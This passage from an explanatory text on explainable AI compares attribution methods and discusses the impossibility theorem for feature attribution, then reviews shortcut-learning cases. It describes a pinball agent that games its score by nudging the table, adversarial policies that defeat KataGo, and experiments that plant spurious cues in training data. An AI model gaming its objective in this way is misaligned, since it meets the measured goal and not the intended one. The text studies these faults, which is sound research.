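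LRP and SHAP give different answers for the earlier toy network with 15 parameters, which compares a left pixel of 0.8 with a right pixel of 0.2 and outputs a total of 2. LRP, in a version that leaves the biases out of the division, assigns the whole 2 to b₁ and then to a₁, because the other two hidden units are at zero. The pixels contributed 0.8 and −0.2 to the 0.6 at a₁, so the left pixel gets 2 × 0.8/0.6 = 2.67 and the right pixel gets 2 × (−0.2)/0.6 = −0.67. For SHAP, an absent pixel is treated here as black. The total is −2 for a black image, 3.2 with only the left pixel and −2.8 with only the right pixel. Restoring the left pixel therefore adds 5.2 if it comes first and 4.8 if it comes second, or 5 on average.

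| Method | Left pixel | Right pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| LRP | 2.67 | −0.67 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 5.33 | −1.33 | 4 |
| SHAP, black baseline | 5 | −1 | 4 |

All four methods correctly show that the left pixel raises the total and the right pixel lowers it. They differ in how much importance they give each pixel, though none contains an error. The gradient assigns the two pixels equal importance, while SHAP assigns the left one five times as much as the right.

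### Completeness, linearity and the choice of baseline

The last two rows of the table add up to 4 because the total is 2 for the image and −2 for the black baseline. This property is called completeness. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′),

where φᵢ is the score of pixel i. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, argue that completeness gives the size and sign of a score a meaning, since a score of 5 means that the pixel accounts for 5 units of the difference.

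A method is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores, φ(af + bg) = aφ(f) + bφ(g). For example, a linear method's heat map for the average of two networks' outputs is the average of their heat maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. The plain gradient is linear but not complete.

Neither property determines which baseline to compare the image with. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes half of the output to each input. With (1, 0) as the baseline, it attributes all of it to x₂, because only x₂ changes. Both results are correct, since each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

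Two complete and linear methods can disagree even with the same baseline. For a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while SHAP splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either result is somewhat subjective. SHAP also runs the model on mixtures of image and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, blacking out half the pixels at random disrupts the usual similarity between neighbouring pixels.

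### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, which both seem reasonable to require, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves if the model comes from a moderately rich class.

An example with one input shows why. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two models. The first is g(x) = x. The second, f, rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for both. For f, integrated gradients gets this 1 by adding a rise of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 and a fall of 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

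Suppose someone wants to know whether slightly increasing the input from x = 1 would raise the output. It would for g, whose slope there is +1, but it would sharply lower the output for f, whose slope is −5 just below x = 1 and whose line continues downwards. The attribution is 1 in both cases, so someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart. Always answering "raise" is right for g and wrong for f. Answering "raise" with probability p is right for g with probability p and for f with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities of being right add up to 1 under any rule that uses only the attribution, so no such rule can improve on that total.

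The theorem extends this from one input to many. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that if a method is complete and gives zero to pixels that have no effect, the score for a function of one pixel must be the function's value at the image minus its value at the baseline. If the method is also linear, the same holds for each pixel in a model that adds up a separate function of each pixel. Any pixel's score could therefore come from a function like f or one like g, and the heat map would look the same.

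The result needs two conditions. First, the class of models must be rich enough for the function to change direction between the baseline and the input, so that it can be altered there without changing near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Between 0 and 1, f equals 2.5 × ReLU(x) − 7.5 × ReLU(x − 0.8), which is a network with two hidden units. Second, the question must concern the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input that excludes at least part of the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three such tasks: describing local behaviour, spotting features that a model should not rely on, and recourse, which means advising someone what to change to get a different output.

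The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, but not the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, each of which lacks at least one of the two properties. Methods outside the theorem can also fail. The plain gradient gives the right answer in this example, +1 for g and −5 for f, but it assigned no credit to the input in the network that levels off. LRP scores depend on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes, so the theorem does not apply straightforwardly to LRP. LRP still fails on this example, because it must assign the whole output of 1 to the only input.

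The result is that an attribution method with both completeness and linearity cannot guarantee that its scores reveal the model's local behaviour. Later papers sometimes misstate this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both.

### Running the model again

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the exact question and answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For the two models above, one extra run is enough. At x = 0.99, g gives 0.99 and f gives 1.05, so lowering the input slightly reduces the output of g and raises that of f.

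An image of 224 × 224 pixels divides into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Testing whether the label would stay the same if any one square turned grey therefore takes 196 runs of the network. Testing every pair of squares takes another 19,110. When there are too many possible changes to try them all, a random sample can be tested instead. If at least 5% of the changes would flip the label, 59 random ones have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Pomerleau's sensitivity analysis of ALVINN, which shifted the road to every position and angle, was an early example of this approach.

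Repeated evaluation also has a weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues had raised against tests that delete pixels. The altered pictures can look unnatural, and the output may drop only because the network was not trained on anything like them. Replacing grass with a plausible guardrail is a better test than replacing it with a grey square, but somebody has to create the guardrail image. Like Krishnan's advice, this remedy works best for faults that people already suspect.

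### Replies from defenders of attribution

In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar, who wrote a book about SHAP, objects to what he calls "explainability perfectionism". He argues that a scenario in which a method misleads is not a reason to abandon it. He would judge a method by whether it does more good than harm across its actual uses, though he admits that measuring this is hardly feasible.

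Molnar also points out that SHAP gives sensible results for simple models. For a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times its value, minus the feature's average effect. The theorem does not contradict this, because a class of only linear models does not contain f. For models that add up a curve for each feature, a plot of SHAP scores over many inputs traces the curves. This suggests a partial way around the theorem, which concerns what people can infer from the attribution at a single input. With the baseline at 0, the attribution for f is 2 at x = 0.8 and 1 at x = 1, so the two attributions together reveal the fall that neither reveals alone. But computing them amounts to running the model repeatedly. Molnar's examples also use tabular data, and plotting a curve for every pixel of an image would be much harder.

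Samek and Müller defend heat maps by their results, since heat maps have exposed classifiers that relied on accidental cues such as a copyright watermark, in one case after the organisers of a contest had overlooked it for years. Such a discovery does not require a guarantee that the heat map is right, because a researcher who sees a bright patch over a watermark can remove the watermark and run the network again. The second run provides the evidence and would expose a misleading patch, so such a patch does little harm. The theorem is a more serious problem for someone who relies on a heat map without checking it, or who takes a dark area to mean that the network ignored that part of the picture.

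So the proof shows that these scores can't be trusted across all networks and all questions about local behaviour. It does not show that a particular heat map is wrong, or how often trained networks bend between baseline and image as f does. If a network is nearly straight over that range, the scores will be a good guide to its slopes, but the heat map cannot show whether it is.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, take a position between the two sides. They treat an explanation as a statistic, a few numbers that summarise a complicated function, as an average summarises a data set. A statistic is useful if people know which question it answers, though even then they often misread it, as scientists do with p-values. Counterfactual explanations meet this condition because they answer the question "What would need to change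 to get a different prediction?" In their view, most attribution methods do not. These methods are all meant to show which features are "important", yet they give very different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In Molnar's experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture, but he calls his examples anecdotal, and the comparison is better evidence.

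Sarpong and Commey draw a milder conclusion from the disagreement. Because every method depends on assumptions, such as the baseline or what counts as an absent pixel, they want researchers to report these assumptions with the heat map, and they supply a ten-item checklist. This would make heat maps easier to compare and reproduce, but a driver or a doctor still would not know from it whether the chosen baseline suits their question.

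### Later theory

Another line of defence is to show that a method is the only one with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and colleagues made such a claim for integrated gradients in 2017, but other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the claim by giving four sets of conditions and proving, for each set, that only integrated gradients satisfies it. One set consists of linearity, completeness, a zero score for inputs that have no effect, and a rule about how scores must compare when one input influences the output more than another. These proofs are a good reason to choose integrated gradients if the aim is to divide up the difference from a baseline. They don't exempt it from the impossibility theorem, which applies because integrated gradients has two of these properties.

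Taimeskhanov and Garreau are more critical of the usual conditions. They prove that for a smooth model, any method that is complete and linear and gives zero to irrelevant inputs must produce the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the remainder is at most L × d × M / 2, where d is the number of inputs, M measures how sharply the model curves and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. For a model with no curvature, the remainder is zero and all such methods agree. They suspect that known weaknesses of gradient times input, such as a tendency to pick out edges whatever the network has learned, carry over to the whole family. They may be right, but the bound is loose for images, because a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and so even slight curvature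 allows a large remainder.

One proposal keeps linearity and drops the other conditions. It first assigns scores to the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and then builds any other continuous model as a sum of these. Different ways of scoring the box models lead to different existing methods, so this approach makes the initial choice visible but doesn't show which choice is right.

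Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved a further limit that does not come from completeness. No single method can both give usable advice on recourse and be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores. Suppose a system accepts images with a brightness of at most 40 or at least 60, and the photographer can change the brightness by up to 10. At 49 the only useful advice is to darken the picture, and at 51 it is to brighten it, so the score must switch from negative to positive somewhere between the two. If the score changes smoothly, it passes through zero, where the photographer gets no advice although a remedy exists, and if it jumps, the method isn't robust. One solution they discuss is to report more than one attribution, so that at 50 the photographer would learn of both options.

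Caraker and colleagues also proved that if two features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when a model is retrained. One training run may rely mainly on the first feature, and an equally good run mainly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then put the two features in opposite orders. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, and a complete one must rank every feature without ties, so it must put one of the two first. The researchers checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the scores, and reporting a tie where the order keeps changing.

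Their rankings are for whole data sets, mostly tables, not single pictures. But neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so two equally accurate classifiers could probably rely on different parts of the same object. Averaging the classifiers' heat maps would then give a steadier map, but it would describe a group of networks. That could help an engineer who wants to know what a type of training tends to produce, but to find out why a particular van swerved, an investigator needs an account of the network that was steering it.

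## High-scoring image classifiers and game players that relied on the wrong cues

Heat maps are not guaranteed to be accurate, but odd-looking ones have prompted tests that revealed several well-known faults. Researchers found other faults by trying systems in new settings or by attacking them. All of these systems had done well on the usual measures, so the cases are directly relevant to the claim that good test results are enough.

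Such faults are often called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching its questioners' faces, and could not answer when it couldn't see them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this research, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as people intend it. A model takes a shortcut if it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how people collect the data, for example if only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. Collecting more varied pictures would remove the signature problem, but most of the waterbirds would still be on water.

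According to the survey, networks tend to learn whichever cue is easier, and the shortcut may even be more reliable in the training data than the intended cue. For example, a watermark looks the same in every image, unlike a horse, whose shape changes with its pose.

### The watermark on the horse pictures

The best-documented case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that label the set's twenty kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. The Fisher vector classifier describes small patches of a picture with hand-designed measurements, summarises the patches statistically for eight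 areas of the picture, and passes the summary to a linear model.

The Fisher vector classifier and the deep network were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision reaches 100% if every picture with a horse ranks above every picture without one. The researchers then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest over a small copyright tag in the lower left corner.

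About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, because they came from the same horse-themed website. When the researchers cut the tag out of a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network.

The classifier that relied on the watermark was the simpler Fisher vector one, not the deep network, although people often tell the story as a failure of deep learning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, for example, includes the tags in a passage on what goes wrong with deep learning models. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate numbers for each area of the picture, so a tag that is always near the same corner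 is easy to pick up. The deep network had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses, so it had features that responded to horses. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a network without ImageNet.

The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. It treated boats below the horizon as evidence against the label because they hid some of the water. It classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. Even so, its average precision for boats was 70.88%, well above its average of 59.99% across all twenty classes.

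### Grouping heat maps to find faults

Looking through heat maps one at a time is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heat maps for a class into groups. It first makes a heat map for every picture in the class and shrinks each one to a 20 × 20 grid. It then links each heat map to the few most similar to it and uses linear algebra to work out how many separate groups the links form.

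That last step is easiest to follow with only four heat maps. Suppose that A and B are bright in a corner, C and D are bright in the middle, and each is linked to the one it resembles. Write a table W with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and a table D that lists how many links each heat map has. The difference between them is

L = D − W =

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
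| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of L, numbers that describe how it stretches space, are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros equals the number of groups with no links between them, here two. Real groups usually have a few stray links, so their eigenvalues are close to zero rather than exactly zero. The analyst looks for a sudden jump in the eigenvalues after the first few, then examines the pictures in each group.

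SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse images into four groups. In one group, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, they highlighted hurdles and other features of a riding competition. The other two groups contained images with the copyright tag, one in portrait format and the other in landscape.

The method also exposed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all twenty classes by eye. In a small group of aeroplane pictures, the heat lay along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the gaps by repeating the border pixels. This added smooth blue bands above and below photographs of aeroplanes in clear skies, and the network had learned to use these bands as evidence of an aeroplane.

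To check this, the researchers filled the gaps in other ways. Mirror images of the picture's own content, a random colour, random speckle and sky blue all lowered the average aeroplane score, speckle the most and sky blue the least. Smooth bands of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score of pictures with no aeroplane in them. This is good evidence that the bands affected the output, but weaker evidence that they did much harm. The network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, its average precision for the class was 88.08%, and the researchers measured changes in its score, not how many labels became wrong. They warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky might set off many false alarms, but they did not test this.

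SpRAy probably works best on cues that stay in one place, such as a tag in a corner or a band along an edge, because it compares heat maps cell by cell. A texture that could appear anywhere in the picture would be harder to group. A person also has to recognise that a group is suspicious. The hurdles, for example, might seem a sensible clue in a collection with many showjumping pictures.

The most famous picture in this literature shows a husky that a classifier labelled a wolf because it stood in snow. It comes from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper in which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then asked students whether they would trust the classifier, before and after showing them which parts of the pictures it used.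 Lapuschkin and colleagues list the example alongside accidental faults, but the researchers created this fault themselves, so it is evidence of how people respond to an explanation and not of how often classifiers go wrong.

### X-rays from different hospitals

In medicine, researchers have mostly found shortcuts by testing a network on data from another hospital. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both institutions reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two,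 but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

The likely reason is that the network could use the hospital as a clue. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.861 without any information about the patient's lungs. Another network could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

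A network may perform worse at a new hospital because patients, machines and labelling differ, so a drop in performance does not by itself prove that it was relying on markers. Zech and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the mix of training images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in the images from one hospital as in those from the other, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals than when pneumonia was equally common in both sets. The advantage did not carry over to images from Indiana.

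Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported a similar problem in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, developers often collected X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. The resulting networks were highly accurate on held-out images from the same sources but did much worse on images from new hospitals. That drop in accuracy revealed the problem, and heat maps helped to explain it by highlighting, among other things, lettering and markers near the edges of the X-rays.

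As with ALVINN, testing on held-out images from the same source could not have revealed either problem. The kind of trials London recommends could have, if they included hospitals that had supplied no training images.

### Pinball without flippers

Game-playing networks can also raise their scores in ways nobody intended. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played Video Pinball on an emulated Atari console and scored higher than people do. It steered the ball entirely by nudging the table and never used the flippers, which keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. It had learned to stop nudging just before the game would declare a tilt and penalise the player.

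Its strategy had two stages. It first nudged the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved the ball to the left side, where it could pass through another pipe repeatedly for points. The heat maps matched these stages. The heat was first on the ball, the right-hand pipe and the icons that count the passes, then shifted to the left-hand pipe after the fourth pass, with almost no heat on the flippers.

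Whether this nudging is a fault depends on what the network was for. Its designers trained it to score points, and it did so within the rules of the emulated game. On a real pinball machine, a few nudges of that strength would end the turn. The problem was therefore in the goal, whereas in the horse case it was in the misleading pictures. Training the pinball player on more games would not have helped, because nudging would still have been the best way to score.

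The heat maps made it obvious that the network never used the flippers, and Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that a person watching the game would need many more rounds to notice this. That may be true, but a simple log of button presses would also have shown it. Pinball is therefore rather weak evidence that people need explanations to find faults in game-playing networks. The heat maps were more useful for following the strategy from one stage to the next.

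The choice of heat map also mattered. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, the network learned to dig a tunnel at the side so the ball would bounce around behind the wall. Heat maps made with relevance propagation showed the tunnel becoming more important after about 40 rounds of training. Those made from plain gradients never highlighted the tunnel, so an analyst who relied on them would have missed the strategy.

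In normal play, the software replaced a tenth of the Breakout network's moves with random ones, which hid another fault. When a test removed the random moves, the network could get stuck late in the game. After missing the ball, it kept choosing to move right, although the paddle was already against the right-hand wall and the game was waiting for the "fire" button to release a new ball. Since the screen didn't change, the network received the same picture each time and chose the same move indefinitely. With the random moves, one would eventually be "fire", and the game would continue.

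### Go programs that misjudge a loop

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by self-play. It combines a network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers before each move. It is already superhuman at 64 visits by the estimate of Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

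Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it exploited a weakness that is much harder to fix. The new attacker lets KataGo build a chain of stones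 that closes into a loop around a small group of the attacker's stones, while it surrounds the loop from outside and eventually captures the whole chain. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, who see the threat to the loop and deal with it.

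People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied records of the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several other leading programs. The attack therefore relies on a general flaw that a person can describe and exploit, not on an odd sequence of moves that only a machine could find.

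The loop itself seems to cause the mistake. According to KataGo's author in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, KataGo judges the position correctly if someone edits the board to break the loop. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a loop and one without, and found sharp differences in a few parts of the 26th layer. One conjecture is that the network estimates the number of empty points next to a chain by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours. That would work in nearly every position, but might go wrong when the chain forms a loop.

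### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such loops, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won almost no games against the retrained networks. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

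Tseng and colleagues went on to test attacks on newer networks. One attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the same research group. The developers also added positions from this attack to the training. Another attacker, which uses a larger, longer loop, then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The 65% and 56% results involve different networks and attackers, so comparing them doesn't show how much extra search helps.

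| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won by the cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, before retraining | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the latest KataGo. The final version of KataGo nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker, trained against this final version, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that was not involved in the earlier rounds also used a loop, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence. People find the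 loops similar and equally easy to handle, but training on some of them did not enable the network to handle the others.

The retrained networks also had at least one unrelated weakness. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

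*Adversarial policies in Go*, the research group's website, lists five other programs that lose to loops: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. All five use convolutional networks, so the group tested whether this design was the cause by training a Go program built on a vision transformer. That program lost to loops as well. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so the opponent seldom exploits the mistake.

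There is little sign that the problem has been solved. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of self-trained programs. It also mentions that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn early. In 2026 KataGo released a transformer network, which AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, describes as its strongest and less likely to misread complicated fights. No published test seems to have settled whether cyclic attacks work on it, but the earlier defeat of a transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design is safe.

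These results suggest that testing a Go program gives weaker evidence of its reliability than the game's fixed rules might imply, because opponents vary. KataGo played its millions of practice games against itself, and they were good evidence that it would beat people who play normally. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness, which suggests that it rarely matters unless an opponent looks for it.

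### Image questions in 2026

The image classifiers in these cases are old, and the leading systems that interpret pictures in 2026 are far more capable. Most are large language models that also accept images and answer questions about them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of which include a picture. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

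The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

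Part of this drop is arithmetic, because small error rates add up over 16 tries. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row about 70% of the time (0.978^16). Its actual figure was 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated on certain questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

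Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Another language model assigned these causes, and a second one that checked its work put the visual share at 72%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

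Small changes to a question sometimes had a large effect on the models' accuracy. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, and 11 on the other three combined. Similarly, the Go programs could handle one loop but not another that looks equally easy to a person.

However, the exam does not show that these models rely on wrong cues, because a model that miscounts mugs gets the same score whether it used a misleading cue or could not make out the steam. The clearest sign of shortcuts is the 8% of wrong answers in which a model gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise.

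Its error rates are also not typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had already failed on it. For comparison, *HumanVQA* (2026) collected human answers to questions about images from existing tests. On 518 of its questions, at least 85% of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all got 261 of these right, and only two were missed by nine or more models. So each model still makes mistakes on easy pictures, but nearly all of them fail on the same picture only rarely. On another 18 questions, all eleven models were right and at least half of the people were wrong.

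### How the faults came to light, and how common they are

Researchers found the watermark and the blue bands by using explanations. They found the X-ray shortcuts, the stalled Breakout player and the errors on easy pictures through tests, and the weakness in Go through an attack. These cases only partly support either side in the dispute over testing, since the researchers still had to change the pictures to confirm what the heat maps suggested.

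Ordinary scores would not have revealed these faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their two classifiers class by class and found the biggest differences for birds, dogs and sheep, and nothing remarkable for horses, boats and aeroplanes. Splitting the horse pictures by whether they had a tag did reveal that the Fisher vector classifier depended on it, but only somebody who already suspected the tag would think to do this. Such a split can also wrongly suggest that a classifier uses a particular cue. The deep network found horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but its heat maps highlighted the horses, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and the riders' knees.

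Testing the classifier on horse pictures from other websites might well have exposed its reliance on the watermark without any heat map, much as Indiana's X-rays exposed the hospital shortcut. The Go attack is a stronger example of finding a fault through testing, because nobody had to suspect loops beforehand. Krishnan's advice to test directly for specific faults seemed least useful for faults that nobody has thought of, but an automated search can find some of these too. Such a search needs a way to try millions of cases easily and get a clear result for each one. This is possible in games, but only in simulation for hospitals and roads.

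These cases prove that a classifier or game player can score very well for bad reasons, but we cannot tell from them what share of high-scoring systems do. Researchers publish the faults they find, attackers look for the worst case, and the picture questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam were included because models had failed on them. Failing to find a fault also does not prove that a system has none. The researchers who discovered the blue bands had already looked through heat maps for all twenty classes and seen nothing wrong with the aeroplanes.

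## Experiments with planted faults in image classifiers

To test whether a search for faults works, researchers can plant a fault. They add a cue, such as a watermark, to most of the training pictures in one class and train a network on them. Then they check whether an explanation reveals the cue, or whether a repair stops the network from using it. The wolf classifier that relied on snow was an early, informal example.

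### The arithmetic of a planted cue

Take 1,000 pictures in two equal classes, with a watermark on 2% of class A and 98% of class B:

| | No watermark | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 490 | 10 |
| Class B | 10 | 490 |

A classifier that relies only on the watermark classifies 490 + 490 = 980 pictures correctly, or 98%, and it will do equally well on new pictures with the same mix. It is always wrong on the two rare groups, A with a watermark and B without one. If the watermark is equally common in both classes, the classifier's accuracy drops to 50%.

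A classifier that uses the real difference between the classes could label every image correctly, but its training accuracy would be only two percentage points higher than the watermark reader's. A large network that relies on the watermark can close that gap by memorising the 20 exceptions. Researchers therefore often report the average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. For the watermark reader it is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100)/4 = 50%.

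Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built several data sets with these proportions. In the simplest, the network must decide whether a small red square is dark or bright, and the planted cue is the brightness of the background. Their network scored 97.5% on held-out pictures with the same mix, but only 51.1% on a test set with equal groups and 1.8% on its worst group, so it had evidently learned almost nothing about the square.

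Planting a cue does not guarantee that the network will use it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired five kinds of sound with a background, such as birds with wind. In four pairs, removing the background made the classifier significantly worse, but the network trained on dogs with a ticking clock did about as well without the clock. *MIMM-X* (2025) checks for this in chest X-rays by testing each network on data where the correlation between cue and label is the same as in training, absent or reversed. A network that relied only on a planted watermark would score 98%, 50% and 2% respectively.

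The cue must also leave the real evidence intact. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) added a square to one top corner of fox pictures and the other top corner of cat pictures, and made sure that it never covered the parts of the animal that justify the label.

### Scrambling what the network has learned

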